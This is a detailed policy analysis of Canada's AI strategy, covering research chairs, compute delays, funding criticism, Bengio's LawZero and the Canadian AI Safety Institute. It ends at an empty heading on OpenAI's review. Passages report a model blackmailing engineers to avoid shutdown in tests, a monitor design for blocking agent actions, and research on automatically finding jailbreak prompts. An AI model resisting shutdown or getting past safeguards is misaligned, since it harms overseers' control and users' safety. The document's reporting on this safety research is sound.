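When CIFAR's staff wanted to do more on responsible AI, they lacked a budget for it. Interviewees described an "extraordinary internationalization of the discourse around AI" and said working with foreign partners had become essential. The second phase's budget did not cover this work, so CIFAR and the other participating institutions paid for it themselves. The third recommendation, meant to fix this problem, is only that the ministry "explore approaches" to funding.

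The government had expected to deal with some of the harms by law. When it launched the second phase, it cited the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Government of Canada, 2022). The Act, which Parliament never passed, would have required organisations to identify, assess and reduce harms to health, safety and security.

### Computers that arrived late

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which provides computers to academics, had C$40 million to build systems for AI researchers, with priority for the chairs. It expected to choose the systems and start allocating time on them by mid-2023. The last steps slipped to as late as the first months of 2025:

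| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Asking suppliers for information | 3 months |
| Calling for bids | 1 to 1.25 years |
| Preparing data centres | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Choosing the systems | 1.75 years |
| Allocating computing time | 1.5 years |

The alliance planned to spend about C$619,000 in 2022-23 but spent nothing. The next year it spent C$1.2 million of a planned C$2.3 million. ISED attributes the main delays to the number of organisations involved and a shortage of equipment. The partners also took time to agree on how to share the processors. The institutes wanted the machines quickly, while the alliance and the ministry added steps to make access fair across the country. Interviewees said nobody had explained those steps clearly in advance, which made it hard for the institutes to plan.

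The delay came as large language models were spreading quickly and researchers needed far more computing power to study them. The government responded with C$2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget, but interviewees said that this money had "yet to hit the ground". The shortage would have affected chairs who wanted to run safety tests on large models as well as those who wanted to make the models more capable. The evaluators didn't ask which projects had to wait. Since the alliance gave priority to certain people rather than certain subjects, its system would have done little to favour safety even if the computing power had arrived on time.

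### The earlier assessments

The 2022 evaluation covers CIFAR's federal funding from April 2016 to March 2021, including most of the strategy's first phase. It draws on 219 survey replies (a 30% response rate), only about 52 of them from chairs, as well as 31 interviews, five case studies, documents and programme data. Its 15 findings are mostly favourable, and its two recommendations concern better publication data and more opportunities for under-represented groups. ISED's *Management Response and Action Plan* accepts the findings and promises action by 31 March 2023.

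The first-phase targets were no more demanding than the later ones. CIFAR's target was for chairs to take part in five international policy consultations by March 2023, but they had already taken part in 118 by March 2021. The target for partnerships was 46 by March 2020, and a year later there were 202.

The 2022 evaluators were more open about the limits of their evidence, however. They warned that interviewees who ran the programme or received its money might give flattering answers, that other funders made it hard to isolate the federal contribution, and that researchers' own reports included implausibly high numbers and papers counted twice. They had also wanted to survey students, but CIFAR had contact details for only one group of early-career researchers. The later evaluation lists only two limitations: some projects were too new to judge, and other federal programmes made it hard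 to attribute results to this one. The evaluators tried to address the second by asking the people involved, but their report doesn't mention that those answers might be biased.

Accenture and CIFAR's 2020 assessment is weaker than either. Accenture, a consulting firm, shares the copyright with CIFAR, and the contributors include Elissa Strome, who led the strategy at CIFAR. The appendix calls the work an "initial discovery exercise". The assessment uses more than 50 indicators from public sources and CIFAR's own data, and mostly compares Canada before and after 2017. Its headline results include more than 45 companies investing in AI laboratories and the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, though the prize recognised work from long before the strategy. Another headline result is 50% growth in foreign investment in information and communication technology,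 from C$16.5 billion to C$24.8 billion. That growth was across a whole industry, and a C$125 million research programme can hardly explain most of it.

A chart in the assessment shows why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The number of AI companies in Canada grew by 41% in 2016, before the strategy existed, and by 37% in 2017, but by only 17% in 2018 and 7% in 2019. The slowdown doesn't mean that the strategy held companies back, since databases often take time to pick up new firms. But the boom began before the strategy, and the assessment includes no estimate of how it would have continued without the money.

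Strome (2020), in *A look toward 2030*, cited the Accenture assessment as evidence of the strategy's success and wrote that foreign investment in the sector had doubled, although the assessment put the increase at 50%. The ministry's 2022 evaluation repeated the assessment's figures for investment, laboratories and start-up funding, so it relied partly on claims that the programme's own managers had helped to write.

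On responsible AI, the assessment lists declarations (such as the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles whose development the Université de Montréal led), councils and international partnerships. It also counts more than 500 Canadian publications since 2017 on AI and social topics, but doesn't report how many came from the institutes or how many would have appeared anyway.

### Who benefited

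The best-known independent criticism concerns who received the money. *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (Brandusescu, 2021), published by McGill University, examined federal spending on AI as a whole. Brandusescu searched the government's grants database for terms such as "machine learning" and interviewed 53 officials, executives, policy experts and academics. The search found C$1.1 billion in awards between September 2007 and June 2020, according to *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group* (Hemmadi, 2021). For-profit organisations received 71.7% of the money, non-profits and charities 15.7%, and universities 12.6%. Organisations in Quebec received more than two-fifths, and the three northern territories received nothing.

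Brandusescu argued that the government was paying companies to develop a technology that could invade people's privacy or treat them unfairly, without clear rules for its use in the private sector. Her proposals included annual reports or quarterly budgets from heavily subsidised companies and projects, and more money for social scientists who study the effects of AI.

Hemmadi asked the innovation ministry whether its grants to AI companies came with ethical requirements. A spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that AI should reflect Canadian values such as human rights and inclusion. Strome replied for CIFAR that Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto already had long histories of AI research, that some chairs worked elsewhere, and that CIFAR had a programme on AI and society. The cities' research histories are a fair defence of where the institutes are, but the programme is a weaker point,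 given how little money it had.

The 71.7% figure doesn't describe the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy itself, because the count begins almost ten years before the strategy and includes loans and grants to individual companies. The strategy's first phase paid a non-profit that passed the money to research institutes. The count also relies on a keyword search, which can miss AI projects described in other words. The criticism fits the second phase better, because much more of its money is for commercialisation. *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (Brandusescu, 2025) extends the criticism to the rules for AI, arguing that large technology companies influence the direction of AI governance whether or not the government regulates.

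The Dais, a Canadian think tank, is more positive about the early years in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy*. It judges that the 2017 strategy largely achieved its first aims of building research capacity and putting Canadian researchers at the front of the field. It finds less progress in keeping specialists in Canada, spreading AI through the economy, winning public trust and making sure AI develops in ways that benefit society. The Dais has a small stake in the strategy, since it runs a training programme for non-profits with support from Digital, one of the clusters the strategy funds.

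## Canada's AI researchers: who stayed, who left and who turned to safety

The federal government set up the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy to keep researchers in Canada, and it has funded more of them every year. There were 113 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in 2021-22 and 129 in 2023-24, and Davidson counts 143 in May 2026. Yet by one widely quoted measure, Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. Many of the professors who stayed also work for companies. A few have moved into safety research, the best known being Yoshua Bengio, who says the release of ChatGPT changed his mind.

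### Graduates and professors

Chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023-24, according to ISED, up from 254 a year earlier and almost double the 2026 target of 160. That is about 2.4 graduates per chair. The ministry's figures stop at graduation, so they don't show how many graduates found work in Canada, moved to California or took up safety research.

The ministry also asked chairs whether they had considered posts elsewhere. Of those who replied, 40% had considered posts only abroad, 21% had looked both abroad and at other Canadian institutions, and only 19% had considered no other post. Many of these researchers evidently thought they could leave, so the money may well have kept some of them. But the survey went only to people who had stayed. To estimate how many researchers the programme kept, the ministry would also need to find those who turned down a chair or gave one up.

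Some researchers have given up their chairs. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) says that the programme has funded more than 150 researchers, and 143 chairs were in place in May, so at least eight people must have left. The number could be much higher, since 150 is only a minimum, and some of those who left may have retired.

### What the fall from second to sixth measures

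ISED reports that Canada dropped from second place in 2019 to sixth in 2022 in a ranking of where elite AI researchers work. The ranking comes from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) identifies the best researchers by their papers at NeurIPS, a selective machine-learning conference. It counts researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of the field, and those whose papers the conference selected for a talk as the "most elite", about the top 2% (ISED gives 0.5%).

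ISED attributes Canada's fall to other countries adding AI researchers faster, although Canada kept adding them too. In *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* (Hemmadi, 2024), Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, says the data mainly reflects China's rise. China's share rose from almost nothing to 12%, perhaps partly because more Chinese researchers took part in the conference.

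Strome's explanation is easy to check. If China's rise had reduced every other country's share in the same proportion, each would have kept 88% of what it had in 2019:

| Where elite researchers work | 2019 | 2022, if only China had gained | 2022, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 57% | 57% |
| Canada | 10% | 9% | 3% |

The American share fell by as much as China's rise would predict, but Canada's fell about six points more than predicted. ISED's explanation doesn't fit the elite group well either. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, an increase of 87%. If the number of elite authors grew at the same rate, Canada had fewer than six of them in 2022 for every ten in 2019, a fall in absolute numbers even if its AI workforce as a whole was growing.

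The groups are so small, however, that a few papers could account for much of the change. MacroPolo (2019) counted 113 authors with papers selected for talks at the 2018 conference. Of those, 10% is 11 people and 3% is three or four. One paper by five people in Montreal would add more than four percentage points. The 2022 group may have been larger, but each paper would still add all its co-authors to the count at once.

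The figures for graduates look at least as unreliable. Hemmadi reports that 37.5% of the elite researchers who had done graduate studies in Canada still worked there in 2022, while 43.8% worked in the United States. In 2019, half had stayed and a quarter had gone to the United States. The 2022 percentages match six and seven people out of 16, or a multiple such as 12 and 14 out of 32. The change is worrying for Canada, but a few people moving jobs could have produced it.

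Neither year's rank shows whether the strategy worked. CIFAR named its first chairs only in 2018, so Canada's high rank in 2019 must have been due in large part to researchers who were already there. Canada's rank later fell as researchers became less likely to work abroad. MacroPolo found that the share of top-tier researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% to 42% in three years. The country depends on researchers who move there, since only 2% of the elite group in 2022 had taken their first degree in Canada. It would probably have fallen in the ranking when fewer researchers emigrated, however many chairs it funded.

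MacroPolo's data also ends in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so it misses the hiring boom that followed. Canadian institutions still quote older numbers. When Mila (2026) announced a venture fund in January, it said Canada had roughly 10% of the world's top AI research talent. That matches MacroPolo's figure for 2019 but is three times its figure for 2022.

### Professors with company jobs

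American companies can offer far more money than Canadian universities. Private investment in AI in 2025 was US$286 billion in the United States and US$4.3 billion in Canada, according to Stanford figures quoted in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026). Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, told Forster that almost every other Western country loses talent to Silicon Valley. Ilya Sutskever, one of Canada's best-known losses, left long before the strategy. He had been a student of Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto and went on to co-found OpenAI.

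But a professor can work for an American company without leaving Canada or giving up a chair. In July 2026, 13 of the 99 chairholders from Mohamed Abdalla to Elina Robeva in CIFAR's alphabetical directory listed a company among their affiliations. Six listed Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, one listed Anthropic, and the others listed Cohere (a Canadian model developer), Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung's laboratory in Montreal and ServiceNow.

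Some of these entries are out of date. Michael Bowling's still lists DeepMind, which has closed the Edmonton office he helped lead. Sanja Fidler's lists Nvidia, whose Toronto laboratory she used to head. By August she had raised US$90 million for a new company that uses AI to help robots work in the physical world, according to Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026). Jeff Clune's entry lists Google DeepMind but not Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up he recently co-founded. The count of 13 is therefore a rough guide to how many chairs have company jobs at any one time.

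Joint posts are common elsewhere too. AI World analysed papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that many of the leading authors combined university posts with research jobs at large AI laboratories. Canadian chairs also work with companies in other ways. Aaron Courville of the Université de Montréal said at a meeting of the first group of chairs that half his projects were with local companies, according to Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. Nearly a fifth of the chairs in ISED's survey said their research had led to new companies, 18 in all.

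A university post can also keep someone in the country when a company closes its office there. Bowling, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton led DeepMind's Edmonton office, which has since closed. All three are still professors at the University of Alberta, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in May 2026. They might have stayed anyway, since they had built their careers there, but they didn't need to find new jobs when the office closed.

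The same round of awards shows that the programme does little to favour one kind of research over another, because it lets researchers choose their own topics. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that CIFAR renewed the chairs of both David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety, and Clune, whose company is trying to build AI that improves itself. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Many safety researchers consider self-improving AI one of the most dangerous things a company could build.

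### How many chairs work on technical safety

CIFAR's directory doesn't give research topics, so a count of safety researchers has to draw on other records. The following list covers the same 99 chairs. It includes those who hold a technical grant from CIFAR's AI safety programme, computer scientists who direct that programme, and researchers known for working on the risks of advanced AI:

| Chair | Institute | Reason for inclusion |
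|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Founded a safety laboratory, LawZero |
| David Duvenaud | Vector | Works on AI safety, according to Hemmadi |
| Roger Grosse | Vector | Publishes on alignment; also lists Anthropic |
| Bei Jiang | Amii | Holds a CIFAR grant to study rare failures |
| Zhijing Jin | Vector | Leads a CIFAR project on groups of AI agents |
| David Krueger | Mila | Publishes on alignment |
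| Nicolas Papernot | Vector | Co-directs CIFAR's safety programme |

That makes seven of the 99, or 7%. If the rest of the alphabetical list is similar, about ten of the 143 chairs work on technical safety. The count is probably too low, because it misses people who study safety without a CIFAR grant or a public reputation for it. Some of the seven also work on other subjects.

At least four more people would count under a broader definition. Catherine Régis, a legal scholar, is the other co-director of the CIFAR programme, and Wenhu Chen is on one of its teams, which works on bias against dialects. Blair Attard-Frost studies AI policy, and Reihaneh Rabbany has built a fact-checking tool for journalists.

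In 2026, 8.3% of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences were about safety, by the narrow count described earlier. A share of people isn't directly comparable to a share of papers, but the chairs don't seem much more interested in technical safety than the rest of the field. If the programme had steered its researchers strongly toward safety, the gap would probably be clearer.

Grosse's career shows how flexible funding can help without determining the outcome. He was among the first chairs, and at an early meeting of the chairs he praised Canada for giving him "freedom of thought to go in new directions". He has since turned to alignment and joined Anthropic while keeping his post in Toronto. As a chair he was free to make that change, but he would have been equally free to spend the five years making training faster.

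### From 143 chairs to nearly 200

In May 2026 CIFAR committed the last C$24 million of its C$162.2 million to 42 chairs, an average of about C$571,000 each over five years. That left the programme unable to recruit anyone else without new money. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036, warning of an "unprecedented global war for AI talent".

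The government responded in its June strategy by promising to raise the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200, a plan that CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed. The figure of 130 was already out of date, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* uses 143. An increase from 143 to 200 would add only 57 chairs, fewer than the roughly 70 more appointments BetaKit reports. At May's average, 57 chairs would cost about C$33 million for one term.

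The passage announcing the increase says Canada needs people who can build advanced models, evaluate their safety, commercialise applications and train students, but it does not reserve any chairs for safety. The strategy gives three examples of the institutes' work: an AI note-taker for emergency doctors, tools for finding cancer and stroke earlier, and Rabbany's fact-checker. The money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute is a separate item.

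If the institutes keep nominating the same kinds of people, most of the new chairs will work on something other than safety. Amii, in Edmonton, received 32 of the 42 awards in May, including 20 of the 22 new appointments. Its chief executive, Cam Linke, has said he wants "bilingual" researchers who can bring AI into another field. One recruit, Russell Dinnage, is a biologist from Florida. Recruiting this way is reasonable for spreading AI through the sciences, and it also brought in Attard-Frost, but it isn't designed to find people who study dangerous failures in language models.

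Reserving some chairs for safety would be cheap. At May's average per chair, 20 of them would cost about C$11 million over five years and could triple the number of chairs in technical safety. Most of the people who qualified would already work on the subject, perhaps in Britain or California. Canada would gain safety researchers, and their students might enter the field, but the worldwide gain would be smaller.

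### Why Bengio turned to safety

Bengio founded Mila and helped to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In an open letter about his change of direction, published by the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time, which he now calls "motivated reasoning".

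ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led Bengio to abandon that position. He concluded that very capable systems that nobody knew how to control were much closer than he had thought. He says he couldn't bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance, and he has since devoted himself to reducing the risks. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for governments.

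Bengio wrote this account almost four years after the event, in a letter meant to persuade others to follow him, so he may have made the story neater than it was. But the timing is consistent with his explanation.

Bengio proposes an AI without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. It would only make honest predictions about how the world works. Most leading companies are instead building agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent with a goal can have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. In some test scenarios cited by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown.

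Such a system could help with scientific research and also supervise agents. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk given a few weeks before he launched his laboratory, Bengio (2025) proposed using it as a monitor and guardrail. Suppose an agent managing a hospital's computers is about to delete old files to free up space. Before the command runs, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the command would destroy patient records. If the estimate is above a limit set by the hospital, other software blocks the command. The monitor does not share the agent's goal of freeing up space, so that goal does not bias its estimate.

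The monitor must still predict the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, or it will miss the subtler dangers. That could require a model nearly as capable as the most advanced ones. Critics doubt that the design would be as reliable in practice as in theory. They also point out that keeping up with the leading companies is becoming so expensive that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

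### LawZero and its money

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Mila incubated, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August, when the Gates Foundation agreed to fund work on benchmarks and algorithms.

In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). The laboratory wanted to grow to more than 200 staff. That month, Canada and Germany also signed a declaration on AI that named this research as a possible area for joint work (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology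 Alliance*).

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, the organisation announced (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to secure computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Bengio has said he has a plan to raise billions more.

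The LawZero commitment of up to C$300 million is almost twice the ten-year, C$162.2 million fund that pays for the chairs. Even if Canada pays only half, its C$150 million would be three times what the June strategy set aside for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. One professor's laboratory may therefore do more to increase safety research in Canada than the programmes the government designed itself. However, the final amount could be smaller, and betting on one research idea is riskier than spreading the same money across many laboratories.

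### What public money contributed

Nothing in Bengio's account suggests that public money led him to change direction. The federal strategy had no safety goal at the time, and a product from an American company changed his mind. Hinton began giving similar warnings at about the same time and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Researchers evidently didn't have to depend on a public institute to reach the same conclusion.

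Public funding probably made it easier for Bengio to turn to safety. He had a professorship and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which left him free to change subject, and Mila gave LawZero a place to start. But someone so famous could have found support elsewhere, and private donors backed LawZero before the government did. That freedom would matter more to a younger professor who couldn't raise US$30 million.

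Mila has changed less than its founder. In January 2026 the institute launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, an investment firm. BetaKit reports that the fund aims to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 start-ups from the three national institutes. Asked about the June strategy, Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, talked about retaining talent and producing innovations with social and economic benefits. LawZero is a separate organisation, so Mila could help start it without changing its own priorities.

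The C$300 million can't have steered Bengio toward safety, since he had chosen the subject more than three years earlier, but it may steer the people he hires. The money adds someone to the field if an engineer joins LawZero instead of building sales agents at a start-up, but only moves her to Montreal if she would otherwise have gone to Britain's AI Security Institute. An evaluator could learn a lot by asking LawZero's recruits which other offers they had.

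### The appeal to leave frontier companies

In a letter dated 8 October 2026, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He addressed it to the people he had trained and those who had learned from his work. The week before, he had briefed the UN Security Council on recent incidents in which companies lost control of AI agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke there, and Bengio described their speeches as very similar to his own.

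Bengio believes the companies' safety teams aren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. Executives say they can't slow down alone, since a rival company or China would get ahead. Bengio rejects this reasoning, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He therefore looks to the staff, whose skills the companies need, to slow the race.

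Bengio concedes that there are reasons to stay at an AI company, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Employees can test a model before its release and argue for a delay. If the most cautious people leave, the company may replace them with people who object less. The main disagreement is over how often insiders change a decision. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among colleagues who kept their heads down. Coxon knows the company well, but he is one witness, and the people who leave are probably those who felt they had the least influence.

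Bengio was also recruiting, and the letter presents LawZero as an alternative that answers to no shareholders and needs more people. His interest in hiring doesn't make the argument wrong, and public money makes his appeal more practical, because people who leave a company can continue their safety research in a paid job.

The appeal also applies to some of the professors whom Canada pays to stay. Grosse and the chairs who work at Google DeepMind already have university posts, so they could leave the companies without giving up their research careers. But they would lose access to unreleased models and the computers that run them, which neither a Canadian university nor LawZero can yet replace.

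## The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the 2026 national strategy

The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy never had a budget for safety research. The federal government created one in November 2024, when it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. By March 2026 the institute's research programme had committed about C$4.4 million, much of it to teams with professors who already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. The institute's known model tests are joint exercises with other countries, and no law gives it access to unreleased models. In June 2026 the government promised it another C$50 million under a new national strategy, about 2% of the strategy's spending.

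### How each part of the institute chooses its topics

The institute consists of an office in the innovation ministry (ISED) and two streams of research, according to the ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The office coordinates policy and works with foreign governments, so some of its topics come from international agreements. With Australia, it leads the international network's research on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI). The minister can also assign the institute a question, as he did after a mass shooting in 2026.

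The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, runs the second part, in which the government decides what to study and assigns the work. ISED counts 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents. The briefing doesn't include their budgets or results, or identify who proposed them. If CIFAR's C$27 million came out of the original C$50 million, the council and the office have C$23 million between them, or C$4.6 million a year.

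CIFAR runs the third part, in which researchers propose their own projects. Its co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, the computer scientist at Vector, and Catherine Régis, the legal scholar at Mila. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the research council advising them had nine other members at first, drawn from bodies that include the three national AI institutes. The programme took its first topics from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. CIFAR then invited proposals on broad themes and chose among those submitted.

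The people who guide the programme therefore come largely from the institutes whose researchers apply to it. Bengio, whose report shaped the first topics, received one of the first ten grants. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a country with few safety specialists, but they make the programme less likely to fund someone far outside the existing network.

### The law that Parliament didn't pass

When the institute opened, the government also expected to have a law on AI. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes the institute as one of several measures, including the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government had introduced the Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The institute could have helped the regulator decide what the Act's duties on companies should mean in practice.

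The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and cancels any government bill that has not passed. The institute continued because it depended on a budget rather than the bill. It can fund research and advise ministers, but it has no regulatory authority, so companies can ignore its advice.

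The next government put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI. Régis told the Canadian Press in June 2025 that the worldwide shift from safety to adoption worried her, but that Canada could use its research strength as soft power, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

### Where the first C$4.4 million went

CIFAR has announced four rounds of awards:

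| Date | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten one-year grants of C$100,000 | C$1 million |
| November 2025 | Two research networks with C$700,000 each | C$1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Four grants in the British-led Alignment Project | About C$1 million |
| March 2026 | Sociotechnical projects | Over C$1 million |

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports C$2.4 million for 12 projects in 2025. This covers the first two rounds and is about 9% of the C$27 million. All four rounds, awarded in the first 16 months, come to roughly 16%. If the money has to last five years, an even pace would have used about 27% by then. A slow start is normal for a new programme, and CIFAR also has running costs, but it will have to award grants almost twice as fast to spend the rest on time.

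The C$1 million for the Alignment Project is partly conditional. Brooks reports that each of the four teams receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year totals C$660,000, and the remaining C$340,000 would pay for a second year for two of the teams.

Technical safety work made up two-thirds of the 2025 projects but received one-third of the money. The two networks, which received 58%, both study harms to people: chatbots that treat speakers of some dialects worse, and fake evidence in court. Eight of the ten small grants funded work on making AI systems more reliable or harder to misuse. Another funded a tool to detect disinformation, and the last, on how programmers keep control of AI coding assistants, falls between technical safety and the study of harms to people.

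The Logic reported that each network would have two or three years to spend its money, which makes the networks' share look less lopsided. Their combined funding comes to between C$467,000 and C$700,000 a year, less than that of the ten one-year grants. The longer funding may matter more than the amount. A network can hire a doctoral student who stays with the subject, whereas a team with a one-year grant has to look for its next grant almost immediately.

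All ten of the first grants and three of the four Alignment Project grants went to teams with at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Many of these chairs were not known mainly for safety. The earlier count of technical safety researchers was seven among 99 chairs, and adding everyone with a technical grant from these two rounds would raise it to about 15. A small programme can therefore double the apparent number of safety researchers in a year even if nobody new joins the field.

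It is harder to tell whether those chairs changed direction. They already had five years of flexible funding and could have studied safety without another grant. The extra C$100,000 paid for up to two postdoctoral researchers on each project, and it may influence them more than the professors. Someone who spends a year on AI safety just after a doctorate may build a career in it. CIFAR could check whether this happened by asking these researchers in 2028 what they are working on.

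### What the researchers are doing

The disinformation project, CIPHER, combines AI with human judgement to detect foreign interference in politics. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes a model that works with several kinds of media and learns from experts. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina plan to offer it to civil society groups around the world. Human experts matter because a coordinated campaign can look like popular opinion. If thousands of accounts post the same complaint about a pipeline, software may notice the pattern, but someone who knows the region is better placed to judge whether the anger is real.

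Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal is looking for a faster way to find prompts that get past a language model's safeguards. His method borrows from attacks on image software, in which an attacker calculates which small changes to a photograph's pixels are most likely to make the software mistake a cat for a dog. Text is more difficult because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. An efficient automatic attack would let developers find weaknesses before release and train the model to resist them. It could also help people misuse the model, so Gidel's team will have to decide how much to publish.

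At the University of Toronto, Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories that AI runs by itself. The design includes a recorder like the black box in an aircraft, several AI agents that monitor the work, and a computer model of the laboratory (a "digital twin") that tracks conditions inside it. The grant probably supports some work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, because people who build automated laboratories want them to make discoveries, and a recorder that explains accidents doesn't help with that.

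Bengio's grant is a weaker example. He proposed to infer the hidden reasons behind a language model's output and use them in a guardrail for AI agents. That closely resembles his plan for Scientist AI, and he launched LawZero with US$30 million the same month, so he would almost certainly have done the research without the C$100,000.

The first ten grants should have ended by mid-2026, but CIFAR's January review came too early to report their findings. Its headline numbers (12 projects, more than 55 experts and C$2.4 million) measure activity. Davidson also highlights Vector's study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, and a studio at Mila that develops safeguards for companion chatbots. Both are relevant to safety, but neither is among the 12 funded projects, so they aren't results of those grants.

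### Known risks before existential ones

Papernot and Régis decided early on to put known and emerging risks ahead of existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Most of the first grants address problems that already exist, such as deepfakes, biased chatbots and software errors, while only a few deal with AI systems that might escape human control.

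There were good practical reasons for the choice. Researchers can collect examples of fake evidence and measure whether a tool detects them, but they have no examples of extinction to study. Policymakers also need help with laws they are writing now, and Régis told The Logic that "solid research" should guide them. Canadian professors can study many existing harms with public models, whereas some of the most important work on loss of control requires access to systems that only the leading companies have.

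The case against it is mainly about timing and neglect. A method for controlling very capable AI is useful only if it is ready before companies build such systems, so the research has to start before there is clear evidence of harm. Existing harms already get attention from others, including courts, privacy commissioners and companies that lose customers when a product fails, so a public grant may add more where fewer funders are interested. The public also seems to take the larger risk seriously. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to figures the Government of Canada quotes in "AI for All".

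Some projects serve both purposes. Bengio's guardrail could stop an agent from deleting hospital records this year or from evading its operators later. The rare failures that Bei Jiang studies could be offensive answers or catastrophic ones. Starting with known risks was reasonable for a new programme in early 2025. Keeping that priority is harder to defend after the 2026 incidents in which companies lost control of AI agents, because some of the "future" risk has now been observed. The four grants of February 2026 moved the programme further toward research on loss of control.

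### Which models the institute has tested

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists assessing risks, testing systems and writing guidance among the institute's tasks. But The Logic reported at the time of the launch that the government had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to examine models before their release.

All the tests ISED describes are joint exercises with other members of the international network. The members published their first results at the Paris summit in February 2025. In a later exercise on languages, led by Singapore and Britain, the Canadians contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Such tests are useful because developers do much of their safety training in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Many people in Canada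 also speak these languages at home.

A third exercise covered AI agents. The network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, and Canada took part. The main aim was to develop better methods that several countries could share, not to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. The work gives Canada experience at little cost, but no independent opinion on a new model.

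For that, the institute would need access to models before release, preferably including a version without the usual safeguards. An evaluator who tests only the public product can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

The institute has signed an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. ISED doesn't say which models the institute may examine or when. The agreement is a sensible place to start because a Canadian company has reasons to cooperate with its own government, but most of the concern about frontier AI involves models from American companies.

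Canada's access to one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, went to a different agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. Anthropic limited the model's release because it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and at first no Canadian department had access. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200. The centre is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency and defends networks. It can use Mythos to find security flaws in government systems, which is valuable but different from studying how the model behaves and publishing the results.

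The institute has also begun to advise other testers. In July 2026 it published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends reporting enough about a test for others to understand the results and use them responsibly. By then the institute had already started a much more public examination of an AI company.

### The review of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

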